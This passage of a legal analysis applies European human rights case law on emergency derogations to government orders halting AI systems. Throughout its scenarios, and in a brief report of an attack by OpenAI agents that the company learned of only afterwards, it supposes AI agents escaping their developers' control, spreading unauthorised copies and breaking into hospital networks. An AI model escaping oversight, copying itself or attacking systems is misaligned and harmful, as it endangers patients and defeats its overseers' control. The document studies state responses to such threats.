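A government might answer that although the catastrophe is years away, the last chance to prevent it is much closer. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee heard that nobody can reliably recall some models once they are widely copied. If a model with dangerous abilities spread this way, a state might be unable to withdraw it, even if the danger later became clear.

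The best argument for relaxing the requirement of imminence is that waiting may leave a state unable to prevent the harm. The requirement makes a state wait before it suspends rights, which is usually sensible because the danger may pass, the evidence may improve or a milder measure may work. But waiting is sensible only if the state can still act once the danger becomes clear. If the harm gives no usable warning, or nobody can undo it, the state may have to choose between acting early and not acting at all. On this view, judges should ask how soon the state will lose its chance to prevent the harm, rather than how soon the harm will arrive.

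The existing law gives the argument some support, since the Grand Chamber and Lord Hope both recognised that an attack might come without warning. *Types of emergencies*, from the Estonian online human rights guide inimoigustegiid.ee, goes a little further. It says that a state need not wait for a terrorist attack or an environmental catastrophe if it is sufficiently clear that the crisis is imminent or that its consequences would be much worse without action. But the guide is a secondary source, and the Court has not adopted the second of these conditions as a separate test.

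The Hugging Face attack is a real example of the concern about warning. OpenAI built the agents and was supposed to be monitoring them, yet it learned of the attack only after it had ended. If the target had been a power grid, a rule requiring the state to wait for signs of an attack might have meant waiting until the power failed.

The objection to this reasoning is that it could justify an emergency that never ends. As long as anyone can train a powerful model, a government can say that an irreversible disaster might begin without warning. Governments could say much the same about engineered diseases or nuclear war. The Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, as it confirmed in *A. and Others*, so imminence is one of the few things that prevent a lasting danger from becoming a lasting emergency. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 as a temporary measure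 during its War of Independence. The emergency has continued ever since, and in 2020 Israel used it to issue regulations about Covid-19.

The objection is strong when a government acts on a general fear of AI, but weaker when it can identify the source of the danger. The Court could relax the timing requirement, so that a state would not have to predict the date of the harm, but still require evidence that a particular system or training run could soon put the harm beyond anyone's control. This test would cover the copied system but not most forecasts about the industry as a whole. It would also give the emergency a natural end, for example if investigators found the copies or the company cancelled the run.

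The threat of irreversible harm is also not enough to establish an emergency. Suppose that a company plans to release an engineered fungus next week, and scientists show that it would destroy the country's wheat within five years. This week is the last chance to prevent the famine, so the state should act. But it could forbid the release under ordinary law, since the Convention allows a government to control dangerous property. The deadline makes action urgent, but there is an emergency in the sense of the Greek case only if the state has to go beyond the restrictions on rights that the Convention ordinarily permits.

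### Whether very large harm can make up for a low probability

Supporters of early action could also argue that the size of the possible harm matters as much as its likelihood. A common way to compare risks is to multiply the two. If an event has a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. On this calculation, a small chance of an AI catastrophe could be a much graver threat than the certainty of an attack like the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people.

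The Court does not appear to have ever reasoned this way under Article 15. When it cited the London bombings in *A. and Others*, it did not mention the number of deaths or estimate the probability of an attack. It also did not say that a greater harm would have allowed the government to rely on weaker evidence.

Lord Hope treated the threat of terrorism as an emergency partly because attacks in Britain would have "appalling consequences" for everyone. But he had already found ample evidence that al-Qaeda was able and willing to attack, and he did not use the severity of the harm to fill a gap in that evidence.

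In the Grand Chamber's account of the British proceedings, the only standard of proof discussed was for individual detainees. SIAC held that the grounds for suspecting a man of terrorism could fall "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities", meaning they did not have to make his involvement more likely than not. Nobody set a comparable standard for the emergency itself, so a government can argue that a probability well below one half should be enough.

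The argument would be reasonable up to a point. If engineers thought a dam above a capital had a 5 percent chance of bursting tonight, they would be right to order an evacuation, but nobody would evacuate a city over a 5 percent chance of a burst water pipe. A judge who ignored the difference in severity would miss something important about the danger. The British bombings do not undermine the argument, because the government had feared attacks on the scale of 11 September, and the much smaller attacks of 2005 confirmed only that terrorists wanted to strike.

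The argument becomes dangerous when the probability is little more than a guess. It would justify almost any measure against an imagined harm that is large enough, however small the chance. If one expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 50, a judge would have no good way to choose between them, and an estimate of expected deaths based on either figure would be no more reliable than the figure itself.

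A court could reasonably accept a lower probability for a greater harm once the government had produced evidence of a real and identifiable danger. This would help a government that had found copies of a model but did not know whether they would attack the grid. Judges can check whether the logs are genuine, whether the servers could run the model and whether it succeeded in earlier tests, but they have no similar way to check an estimate of what future models will do.

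## What "strictly required" means

A government that has proved an emergency still has to justify its response. In *A. and Others*, the United Kingdom persuaded the Grand Chamber that al-Qaeda threatened the life of the nation, but lost because its measures went beyond what the emergency "strictly required".

According to the European Court of Human Rights, a measure that encroaches on a fundamental right such as liberty must be a genuine response to the emergency. The special circumstances of the emergency must fully justify the measure, and it must have adequate safeguards against abuse. The Court also considers which rights the measure affects, what led to the emergency and how long it has lasted. States also have a margin of appreciation in deciding what is strictly required.

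A measure must be a genuine response to the emergency, so a government cannot use a flood as a pretext for locking up journalists, however serious the flood is. Most disputes are about measures that are related to the emergency. In those cases, judges ask whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the government aimed its measure at the source of the danger. Safeguards, such as regular review by a court, limit the harm if the government acts against the wrong person.

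The Court set these conditions for measures that restrict fundamental rights. It would probably apply them less strictly to an order that restricted only the use of property, since it takes the nature of the right into account. But Article 15 applies the words "strictly required" to every right from which a state derogates.

### The ordinary test of necessity

Restrictions on qualified rights, such as freedom of expression and freedom of movement, normally have to be "necessary in a democratic society". In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights explained that, to meet this test, a restriction on freedom of movement must answer a "pressing social need", be proportionate to its aim and rest on "relevant and sufficient" reasons. National courts should also check whether a less restrictive measure was available.

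Judges use much the same method for the ordinary proportionality test and the test for derogations. Lord Bingham treated strict necessity and proportionality as the same test. But judges ask whether a measure was "strictly required" only if it has already failed the ordinary test, and this time they weigh it against the emergency.

The word "strictly" is therefore a little misleading. A measure can be strictly required in an emergency even if a state could never lawfully take it in normal times. Detention without charge, as in *Lawless*, is an example.

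For qualified rights, the two tests are harder to tell apart. Judges deciding whether a curfew meets a pressing social need can already take account of a wave of bombings, so they may have little left to consider when they turn to the derogation. There must be some measures that fail the ordinary test but that an emergency strictly requires, or a state would gain nothing by derogating from a qualified right. The Court does not seem to have explained how to identify them.

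### The alternatives in *Lawless*

Gerard Lawless argued that detention without trial was disproportionate even if Ireland faced an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights' *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961) reports that a majority of the former Commission disagreed with him. The judges considered what else Ireland could have done: rely on the ordinary criminal courts, set up special criminal courts under an Act of 1939, use military courts, or seal the border with Northern Ireland.

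The Court thought that no kind of court could have restored order, mainly because it was difficult to gather enough evidence for convictions. A special court might help when jurors are frightened, but it would still have needed that evidence. The IRA and its splinter groups were secret military organisations that people feared. They also carried out most of their attacks in Northern Ireland and did little in the Republic except prepare for raids, so there was less evidence for the Irish police to find.

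Lawless's own history shows the problem. In September 1956 police arrested him and three other men in a disused barn in County Leitrim, where they found a machine-gun, six army rifles, several other guns and 400 magazines. He admitted belonging to the IRA and taking part in an armed raid. But a court acquitted all four men of unlawful possession, because the prosecution had not conclusively ruled out that someone had issued a firearm certificate for the weapons. In May 1957 police arrested him again and found a sketch map for attacking frontier posts, marked "Infiltrate, annihilate and destroy". The court convicted him of possessing incriminating documents and sentenced him to a month in prison, but acquitted him of belonging to an unlawful organisation. He was free by mid-June, less than a month before the government detained him without trial.

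These cases only partly support the government. The acquittal over the guns had nothing to do with frightened witnesses, and parliament could perhaps have prevented similar acquittals by making defendants produce their certificates. The later trial ended in a conviction, though the sentence was short. The judges described both cases in their account of the facts but did not discuss whether Ireland could have changed its rules of evidence or its sentences before resorting to detention.

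The European Court of Human Rights rejected the border closure for a different reason. It held that sealing the border would have had extremely serious effects on the whole population, "beyond the extent required by the exigencies of the emergency". The Court concluded that none of the alternatives could have dealt with the situation, but it did not suggest that the raiders would have got through a sealed border.

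The Court therefore treated detention as the narrower measure. Some 120 other people were in the camp with Lawless, whereas closing the border would have affected everyone who crossed it to work, trade or visit relatives. For each person in the camp, detention was much worse than a closed border would have been. The Court acknowledged its "gravity" and accepted it only together with the safeguards in the Irish law. Under this reasoning, both the severity of a measure and the number of people it affects matter, so a very severe measure against a few suspects can be easier to justify than a moderate one against everybody.

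But the comparison was brief. The Court cited no evidence about what closing the border would have involved, and it did not consider closing only part of it. It also did not ask whether Ireland could have let suspects live at home but required them to report to the police, as France did with some protesters in 2015. A court today would probably ask this. Ireland's best argument was that it had already tried prosecuting people, and the attacks had continued.

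### Why detaining only foreigners failed

In the Belmarsh judgment, the House of Lords examined much more closely how well the measure fitted the danger. Lord Bingham began with three questions from an earlier case: whether the aim was important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure was rationally connected to that aim, and whether it went no further than necessary. The detainees concentrated on the last two.

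Their argument, as Lord Bingham set it out in the judgment that the UK Parliament published, went roughly like this:

1. The emergency was the threat to the United Kingdom from al-Qaeda terrorists and their supporters.
2. Foreign nationals posed much of that threat, but some of it came from British nationals.
3. The 2001 Act allowed the government to detain only foreigners without charge.
4. A detainee could go free by leaving for any country that would take him.
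5. If the authorities could deal with British suspects without detaining them in this way, they had not shown why similar methods would fail with foreigners.
6. Liberty is such an important right that courts must look closely at any restriction of it.
7. The emergency therefore did not strictly require the scheme.

Lord Bingham agreed with this, and held that it was for the state to prove that its measures were strictly required.

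There was good evidence that the threat also came from British nationals. SIAC had found "beyond argument" that it was not confined to foreigners, and the government did not challenge the finding. The Newton Committee, a group of senior politicians and others who reviewed the Act, later reported that British nationals made up almost 30 percent of suspects under the Terrorism Act 2000 in the previous year, and nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities because of suspected involvement in international terrorism.

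The freedom to leave was also hard to defend. SIAC had thought it showed that the government had tailored the scheme to its purpose of protecting the United Kingdom. Lord Bingham could not see why a terrorist who was a serious threat to the country would stop being one in France, where one of the detainees had gone. In February 2004 the Home Secretary argued that letting people leave was a "natural consequence" of using immigration powers, and that deportation disrupted a suspect's activities. The point about disruption has some force, since a man who has to leave his associates in London may find it harder to organise an attack there. But the point about immigration powers did not answer the detainees' complaint, which was that the government had used those powers to deal with terrorism.

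The comparison with British suspects was probably the most damaging part of the argument, because it relied on the state's own conduct. Lord Bingham assumed that the authorities did not simply ignore British suspects. He also noted that SIAC had released one of the foreign detainees on bail, on condition that he wear an electronic tag, stay at home at all times, telephone a security company five times a day, and have no computer or mobile phone. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why conditions like these, strictly enforced, would not prevent terrorist activity.

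If detention was the only way to stop a dangerous suspect, the scheme did nothing about dangerous British suspects. But if the government could stop them in other ways, it did not need to detain foreigners either.

Lord Bingham also thought the Act was too broad because, as he read it, it could cover a member of the Basque separatist group ETA who had no connection with al-Qaeda. The Attorney General undertook not to use it against such people, and SIAC had ruled in 2003 that a detainee had to belong to a group with a direct or indirect link to al-Qaeda. Lord Bingham did not think a person's liberty should depend on "implication, concession and undertaking". He quoted Commissioner Gil-Robles, who had pointed out in 2002 that the Act allowed Britain to detain people who posed no direct threat to it and to release people who supposedly did.

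The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the scheme was disproportionate, but for a narrower reason. It held that the government had used an immigration measure for what was really a security problem. The measure therefore failed to deal adequately with the threat and placed the burden of indefinite detention on only one group of suspects. The Court concluded that the measures were disproportionate "in that they discriminated unjustifiably between nationals and non-nationals". It did not rely separately on the breadth of the Act or on the detainees' freedom to leave, so those points have the authority of the House of Lords but not clearly that of the Strasbourg court.

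Ireland had also released any supposedly dangerous detainee who promised to obey the law, and the Court counted this in Ireland's favour. This is hard to reconcile with Lord Bingham's criticism of the British scheme, since a committed member of the IRA could easily break a promise. One difference is that Ireland required detainees to give up illegal activity, which at least addressed the danger, while the British government required only that they leave the country.

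### The government's answers

The British government's main defence in Strasbourg was that foreigners and British nationals were in different positions. International law allows a state to deport foreigners but not its own citizens, and the government had detained these foreigners only because it could not deport them for the time being. The Court of Appeal had accepted a similar argument in 2002, reasoning that the detainees had no right to remain in the country and only a temporary right not to be removed.

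The Grand Chamber would have accepted a distinction between nationals and foreigners in a real immigration measure. But Parliament had passed this measure to prevent terrorist attacks, which both British and foreign suspects might carry out. Detention without charge was about as bad for a foreign suspect who could not leave because he feared torture abroad as it would have been for a British suspect.

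The government also argued that it was entitled to deal with the greatest threat first, which would free resources for dealing with British suspects. This is generally sensible, since lawmakers can rarely solve a whole problem at once. The Court rejected the argument for lack of evidence, and noted that the national courts had not been convinced that foreigners were the more serious threat. That may be slightly unfair to the government. The Home Secretary had told SIAC that the serious threats came "predominantly" from foreigners, and Lord Bingham accepted that there might be less of a threat from British nationals. But he pointed out that nobody had claimed it was different in kind, so each British suspect could be just as dangerous as a foreign one.

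The government also argued that detaining British Muslims might have helped extremists to recruit. The Court asked for evidence that British Muslims would react much worse to the detention of British suspects than of foreign ones, and the government had none. The Court also noted that control orders, which Parliament introduced in 2005 to restrict suspects, applied to both groups. National courts had apparently not heard either this argument or the one about the greatest threat, so the Court wanted persuasive evidence before accepting either.

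The Court of Appeal had given a better argument for the government's position. It held that Parliament could limit detention to a small class of people because Article 15 allows only what is strictly required, and detaining fewer people interferes with fewer people's rights. Narrowness had also helped Ireland in *Lawless* but did not help Britain, which may seem odd.

However, Ireland chose whom to detain only by suspected involvement in political violence, whereas Britain also selected suspects by nationality, which was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. Lord Bingham quoted the American judge Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1949 that officials can avoid political retribution if they apply a law to only a few people. Voters may be less likely to object to detention without charge if they know it can never happen to them.

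If the Act failed because it covered only foreigners, the government could apparently have fixed it by detaining British suspects too, which is an uncomfortable result. SIAC thought that a derogation "ought rationally" to cover all suspected terrorists who could not be removed, and saw powerful arguments for one. The British government complained that the Lords had not denied the need to detain these particular men. Lord Bingham's comparison with the bail conditions is the best answer, because a government that could control suspects at home would not need to detain anybody. The Grand Chamber did not decide whether a scheme that applied to everyone would have been proportionate.

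In the House of Lords, the Attorney General had relied mostly on a broader argument, that Parliament and ministers, as democratic bodies, should judge what response the emergency required, just as they judged the threat. Lord Bingham thought it was wrong to portray judges' decisions as undemocratic, since Parliament itself had told the courts to apply Convention rights. Six other Law Lords also rejected the argument.

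Lord Walker dissented, and both the government's sparing use of the power and the safeguards on it support his view. The government detained sixteen people in just over three years, SIAC had to review each case every six months, and the power would lapse unless Parliament renewed it. A government that wanted to abuse the Act would probably have detained many more people. But the majority had the stronger argument, because none of this explains why British suspects could remain free.

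### The link with the declared emergency

The British scheme was at least aimed at the danger that had led to the derogation. In *Domenjoud v. France*, the government used powers granted for one emergency to deal with a different problem.

On the night of 13 November 2015, Islamist terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. France declared a state of emergency and notified its derogation on 24 November. It went ahead with COP21, a UN climate summit that ran from 30 November to 12 December. On 25 November the interior minister issued orders against Cédric and Joël Domenjoud, brothers whom he described as leaders of a radical protest movement. Until the summit ended, each had to stay in his own municipality, report to the police three times a day and remain at home from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.

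Nobody suspected the brothers of terrorism. The minister's reason was that violent protests would tie up police who were guarding the country against further attacks. According to the European Court of Human Rights, such an indirect link can justify using emergency legislation if it is strong enough to rule out any possibility of abuse.

Joël won his case and Cédric lost, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning France* (2024), a short notice of the outcome. The Court found that Cédric's curfew did not violate the ordinary right to freedom of movement, so it did not have to decide whether the derogation covered the curfew. Intelligence reports detailed six meetings where he had helped prepare protests against the summit, and his plan to get a job that would let him into the venue. He had reportedly taken part in an attack on a nuclear waste agency's site that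 August, during which people threw Molotov cocktails at police. He denied the allegations but did not try to show that the details were wrong. The Court found a serious risk that he would join in violence at the summit. Because the police were already under heavy pressure, it considered a curfew of about two weeks proportionate.

The evidence about Joël was much weaker. He had helped to organise a summer camp near the nuclear site and had attended some of the meetings about the summit, but the reports did not show that he had been violent or planned to be. He answered the reports' claims in detail and produced six statements from people who said his activism was peaceful. The Court held that neither his radical opinions nor his relationship to Cédric could justify the order. Since the order was not "necessary in a democratic society", the government could defend it only through the derogation.

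Nobody disputed that there was an emergency. The Court also accepted that ordinary French law was inadequate, because it provided no way to restrict the movements of a potentially dangerous person outside a state of emergency. But France had told the Secretary General that its purpose was "to prevent the commission of further terrorist attacks". The Court held that a derogation covers only measures with a sufficiently strong link to its stated purpose, since otherwise the duty to give reasons would be ineffective. It found that the government had not convincingly shown that it restricted Joël's movements to counter terrorism, or that the situation strictly required the restrictions. The Court awarded him €1,500, plus his legal costs.

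Judge Mourou-Vikström dissented on Joël's case. She thought both brothers had helped to plan the protests, and the argument about overstretched police applied equally to them. The majority did not answer this at length. Most likely, the argument depended on evidence about each man. Keeping Cédric at home could plausibly have spared the police a violent confrontation. If Joël was not going to be violent, keeping him at home would have saved them very little work, and checking on him three times a day would have added to it.

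A government might try to avoid this problem by describing its purpose more broadly, for example as preventing terrorism and violent protest, but it would have to defend the broader claim. France would have had difficulty showing that protesters at a climate summit threatened the life of the nation, given that the Court was not persuaded that a night of deadly clashes in Yerevan did so.

### Judging the scheme and the individual case

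The British government also complained that the House of Lords had judged the 2001 Act in the abstract instead of considering how dangerous each detainee was, whether any country would take him and whether surveillance would have been enough. The European Court of Human Rights replied that its approach under Article 15 is "necessarily focused on the general situation" in the country. Judges weigh the state's measures against the threat. If the measures are disproportionate and discriminatory, the judges do not have to examine how the state applied them to each person.

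The nine successful applicants therefore did not have to prove that they were harmless. Some may well have been dangerous, since SIAC cancelled the certificate of only one of the sixteen people the government detained. But the fault was in the law itself, and the government could not use evidence against a particular foreigner to explain why an equally dangerous British suspect was free.

A government that can defend its scheme as a whole may still lose because of how it treated one person. After approving Ireland's detention law, the Court checked whether the government had used it against Lawless for an improper purpose or had gone further than the situation required in his case. It found no sign of either, partly because of his conviction and his association with known IRA members. In *Domenjoud*, the Court accepted that the French emergency law was clear enough and provided for review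 by the courts, but Joël Domenjoud still won because the government had so little evidence against him.

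## How broad a halt order could be

The measures in *Lawless*, *A. and Others* and *Domenjoud* applied to people the government suspected of something. A halt order would also affect people under no suspicion, such as a pharmacist whose stock system runs on the same model as a rogue agent. The broader the order, the more such people it would affect, and the harder it would be for a government to show that the emergency strictly required the order.

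Suppose one identified model has escaped its developer's control. The developer sells it as a chatbot and as agents, and a few dozen companies run licensed copies on rented servers. Some agents have broken into hospital networks across the country, and investigators have found unauthorised copies of the model on servers. Suppose also that judges accept this as an emergency. The table compares five orders the government might then make. No court has ruled on any of them, so the last column is based on analogy.

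| Order | What it adds to safety | Who bears it without posing the risk | Narrower order that might do | Would it probably pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one deployment | Stops the agents known to be attacking, but no other copies | Customers of that deployment | Cutting its internet access | Yes, probably without a derogation |
| Stop every copy of the model | Stops all the copies that officials can reach | Customers whose copies have behaved normally | Letting copies answer questions but take no actions | Yes, if the fault probably lies in the model itself |
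| Stop all training above a computing threshold | Little, unless the escaped model is helping to train others | Every other large developer | Stopping that developer's training | Probably not |
| Close all data centres that run AI | Stops hidden copies in those buildings | Everyone whose data or services are in the same buildings | Isolating particular servers | Probably not, except perhaps for a few hours |
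| Stop all AI services | Little more than stopping the model, and it disables defensive tools | Most of the population | Stopping the model | Almost certainly not |

### One deployment or one model

A deployment is one installation of a model for a particular use, such as the agents a developer runs for its own testing. An order to stop a deployment that is attacking hospitals is easy to defend, because it affects few people besides the deployment's users. The order could still be too weak. If identical agents are running for another customer, the government will have to explain why it didn't stop those too, much as Britain had to explain why dangerous British suspects remained free.

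An order to stop every copy of the model deals with that problem, but it also stops a translation agency's copy that has only ever translated. The best argument for including the agency is that all the copies have the same weights. If the tendency to break into networks comes from the weights, the agency's copy has it too, and nobody can rely on it to stay harmless.

The argument for halting every copy is weaker if the fault comes from how somebody set the model up. For example, a developer might have switched off the model's usual refusals for a hacking test, while the agency's copy still has them. Investigators could check by running a licensed copy under the same conditions as the rogue agents. Until they had an answer, the government could reasonably stop all the copies, since those that seem safe could turn out to be dangerous. Afterwards it would have to let the harmless ones run again.

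A milder order could ban only the model's ability to open network connections and run commands. The agency needs a model that can translate text, and it probably does not need those other abilities. If officials can enforce the ban, they can stop the dangerous behaviour and leave much of the lawful use alone. For copies on customers' own servers, enforcement would depend on inspection or on the customers' honesty, which may not be good enough while hospitals are under attack.

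### Users who had nothing to do with the danger

The closest rulings on harm to uninvolved users are about websites. The applicant in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (European Court of Human Rights, 2012) published his academic work through Google Sites, a service for creating and hosting websites. In June 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered a block on another person's Google site, which allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The next day the telecoms authority told the criminal court that this could be done only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the criminal court agreed.

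Yıldırım lost access to his own site. He suggested blocking only the offending address, but the court refused. He was still locked out in April 2012, although prosecutors had apparently dropped the case against the other site's owner a year earlier because they could not identify the owner.

The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of freedom of expression. The Turkish judges had accepted, without checking, the authority's claim that no narrower measure would work. They had also failed to consider how much lawful information the block made inaccessible.

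In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered the blocking of a news site about electronic publishing. The site shared an IP address with many others, one of which carried folk stories about cannabis. The Russian authorities blocked the address because of those stories, and readers in Russia lost access to the news site for about three months. The regulator did not have to find out which other sites used the address, although a common lookup tool could have quickly listed them. A Slovak non-profit told the Court that Russia had blocked about 6.5 million internet resources by June 2017, and that 97 percent of them were collateral blocks like this one.

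The judges held that even when exceptional circumstances justify a block, the authorities must make sure it "strictly targets the illegal content". They considered any indiscriminate block that also affects lawful sites to be arbitrary.

The European Court of Human Rights decided three similar Russian cases on the same day. Voorhoof (2020), in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia, OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, distinguishes collateral blocking, as in Kharitonov's case, from excessive blocking, where the authorities block a whole site because of one page or file, and from the wholesale blocking of media outlets. In *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), an example of excessive blocking, the authorities blocked a site over one prohibited item and kept it blocked after the item was removed.

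A halt order could be too broad in similar ways. Closing a data centre because one customer runs the escaped model would resemble the collateral block, while closing all of a developer's services because of one model would resemble the excessive block.

In *Kharitonov* the judges objected that the applicant suffered because of an "incidental connection, at the infrastructure level" between his site and someone else's. That objection helps distinguish orders that target a model from orders that target a building. Copies of a model share the weights that may make them dangerous, whereas a hospital's appointment system and a rogue agent in the same data centre share only the building and its power supply.

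These cases are limited precedents for a halt order. Neither *Yıldırım* nor *Kharitonov* involved a derogation, and the folk stories about cannabis at issue in *Kharitonov* posed a much smaller danger than failing hospitals would. The Court also based both decisions on the national law being too vague and giving too little protection against abuse. It therefore did not decide whether the blocking was necessary, or how much harm to uninvolved users is too much.

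However, the objection to vague laws would probably still apply during a derogation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, lawfulness is among the factors judges consider when deciding whether an emergency strictly required a measure. A statute that let a minister switch off "any AI system" without defining the term, or without requiring anyone to check who else would be affected, could fail for much the same reasons as the Turkish and Russian laws.

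### Training, data centres and all AI services

Stopping all large training runs would do little about a model that has already escaped, because its copies would keep attacking hospitals whatever rival companies were training. The government would therefore have trouble showing a strong enough link between the order and the emergency, as France did in Joël Domenjoud's case.

A halt order could be broader if the escaped model had broken into other developers' training systems, or if several companies were training models with the method that caused the fault. Even then, stopping those particular runs would probably be enough.

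A computing threshold is clear, and the EU's AI Act already uses one. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crossing that line brings extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, but does not make the training illegal. A threshold also measures a model's size, which is only a rough guide to its behaviour. It could stop a large model that predicts the weather and miss a small one that specialises in hacking. It is hard to see why a single escaped model would strictly require a training ban, and a parliament that wants a long-term ban can debate one as ordinary legislation.

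Closing all data centres that run AI would do more, because it would also stop copies that investigators had not found, which matters if the model is hidden among thousands of rented servers. But many of these data centres also hold bank records, council websites and emergency call systems, so closing them would cause some of the same disruption that made the escaped model an emergency. The British government has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024.

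Narrower options include switching off only the specialised chips that large models need, blocking outgoing traffic from suspicious servers, and searching one building at a time. Whether these work quickly depends partly on what equipment operators have installed. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would make British data centre operators install equipment for switching off dangerous AI systems and hold regular emergency exercises. Eleven MPs supported it, but the government did not endorse it.

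The equipment would also matter in court. A government would have little excuse for closing a whole building if its data centres could isolate one customer's servers. Without such equipment, it could truthfully say that closure was the only method available at the time, as the Turkish telecoms authority said about blocking Google Sites. But judges might well ask why it had never asked for the equipment, particularly after the incidents of 2026.

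An order to stop all AI services would leave bank records online, but it would cover speech recognition on a phone, fraud checks on card payments and software that helps doctors read scans. Defining "AI" would be difficult, since an email spam filter may use the same kind of mathematics as a chatbot.

An order halting every AI service would add some safety if an escaped model was recruiting other models to help it, but it would also take tools away from the people defending against it. ITPro reported in October 2026 that two British pilot schemes had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that somebody using OpenAI's tools discovered a flaw that same month in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. A government that issued such an order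 would have to explain how hospitals could find such flaws while a rogue model was also looking for them.

### Hospitals, electricity and the right to life

A broad order could also kill people. A hospital that loses its records may give a patient a drug she is allergic to, and a power cut can stop a ventilator in somebody's home. The right to life stays in force during a derogation, and its exception for lawful acts of war would not cover switching off data centres to contain a model.

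A halt order can contribute to a death without violating the right to life. States also have a duty to protect people from the model, and there may be no option that is safe for everyone. In cases on the duty to protect life, the Court generally asks what the authorities knew or should have known, and whether they took reasonable steps.

In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the Grand Chamber held that a state with proper rules in place is not usually itself responsible for a death caused by ordinary medical negligence. It made exceptions where the authorities knowingly endanger a patient's life by denying access to life-saving emergency treatment, or where a structural failure that they knew or should have known about has the same effect. A minister who cut off hospitals after officials had warned that patients would die could come close to the first exception. A system-wide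 failure that nobody had planned for might fall within the second.

*Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) shows how the Court judges a state that uses dangerous means to avert a greater danger. Armed separatists had taken hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre, and the security forces pumped in a gas to knock them out before storming the building. More than a hundred hostages died. The Court accepted the decision to use the gas because the hostages were in real and immediate danger and the gas gave many of them a good chance of survival. But it found a breach of the right to life because the authorities had planned and carried out the rescue and medical care badly.

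By analogy, a government might be entitled to order a shutdown that carried some risk to patients, but still breach Article 2 by failing to warn hospitals. It would have to find out which life-saving systems depended on the affected servers, and either exempt those systems or get substitutes running. The order's lawfulness could depend on whether the government provided generators, paper records and extra staff for ambulance control rooms.

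The hardest case is one in which the rogue model itself runs a vital service. Suppose an ambulance service uses it to dispatch crews. Leaving it on could let it misdirect ambulances, but switching it off without notice might leave callers waiting while staff set up manual dispatch. The government would probably have to accept a delay of an hour or two before the halt so that the service could make the change, unless the model was already causing deaths faster than an abrupt shutdown would.

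Article 2 counts most heavily against closing data centres or stopping all AI services, because officials could not know whom a total shutdown would endanger. They can call the few dozen companies that run one model and ask what depends on it, but they could not do that in one night for every organisation that uses AI.

### An order against foreign developers only

In *A. and Others*, a measure aimed only at foreigners failed because the danger also came from nationals. An order limited to foreign developers could fail for the same reason if domestic developers pose the same danger, even though it would affect fewer companies. A government may still be tempted to issue one, because foreign companies have fewer voters among their staff and their engineers and records are harder to reach.

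An order that names one model avoids this problem even if the developer is foreign. In Britain the developer will nearly always be foreign because, as Smith points out, the country has no developer of its own that makes general-purpose models. The problem arises if an order covers "foreign AI services" but exempts a British bank that runs the same model on its own machines. The bank's copy could be just as dangerous, in which case the order would burden the foreign developer without dealing with all of the threat. The government would need evidence that British copies were safer.

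A government might have some justification for halting foreign-run AI systems while letting domestic ones keep running. Officials may be able to inspect a domestic operator's servers the same day but get no response from a foreign operator. A distinction based on whether officials can inspect a system is much easier to defend than one based on the owner's nationality, although the two will often give the same result. The government would still have to offer foreign companies the same terms, so a foreign company that opened its servers to inspection could also keep its system running.

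Companies have a weaker case than the Belmarsh detainees in one respect, because losing sales is far less serious than indefinite detention. But freedom of expression is a separate ground for objecting to an order against foreign services. Article 10 protects the exchange of information "regardless of frontiers", and the judges in *Yıldırım* said the Turkish blocking law appeared to conflict directly with those words.

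### Copies abroad and published weights

A state's order normally takes effect only on its own territory, but copies of a model can run anywhere. The British government rejected a "kill switch" for this reason in September 2026. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) adds the related concern that British firms rely too much on foreign technology.

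An emergency cannot strictly require a measure that achieves nothing. In *Kharitonov* the applicant complained that the cannabis stories had long been on sale as a book and remained available elsewhere online, so blocking one copy had not achieved its purpose. The judges did not decide that point. A company facing a halt order would make the same argument, and it could quote the British government in support.

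But a measure can be useful even if it addresses only part of a threat. Ireland detained people in the Republic although most of the attacks took place in Northern Ireland, where it had no power to arrest anyone. The Court did not require Ireland to show that detention would end the campaign. The Court would presumably take a similar view of a halt order that removed a substantial part of the danger.

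The size of that part depends on where the model gets its access. If the rogue agents hold passwords that British hospitals gave them, an order to stop using the model in Britain and cancel those passwords would help immediately, even if the weights are stored in another country. If the agents are attacking from foreign servers and have no special access, stopping British customers from using the chatbot would make almost no difference. The government would do better to block the traffic, repair the hospitals' systems and ask the other country to act.

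Openly published weights make the problem worse. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model, an order against it would mainly affect those who obey the law, such as universities, because criminals would keep their copies. The burden would fall on the users least likely to cause harm, which makes the order hard to justify as a response to misuse.

A broad halt order is easier to justify if the model can cause harm without anyone intending it. A careful university could then be hosting a dangerous agent without knowing, so the university's compliance would make people safer. Stopping download sites from offering the weights would also slow the spread of new copies, although it would not recall existing ones. The government would have to say which danger it was responding to, because an order that makes sense for one danger may be pointless for another.

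A derogation does not give a state any new power to seize servers in other countries. A domestic halt might do harm if it just made the developer move its machines abroad, beyond the reach of inspectors. The Law Lords made a similar criticism of the British detention scheme, which let supposedly dangerous men leave for France.

### When nobody can identify the system

The five orders become harder to rank if investigators do not know which model is responsible. Suppose AI agents are breaking into hospital networks, and they could be running on any of ten models. An order to stop one of the ten would be narrow, but if all ten were equally likely to be responsible, it would have a nine in ten chance of stopping the wrong one.

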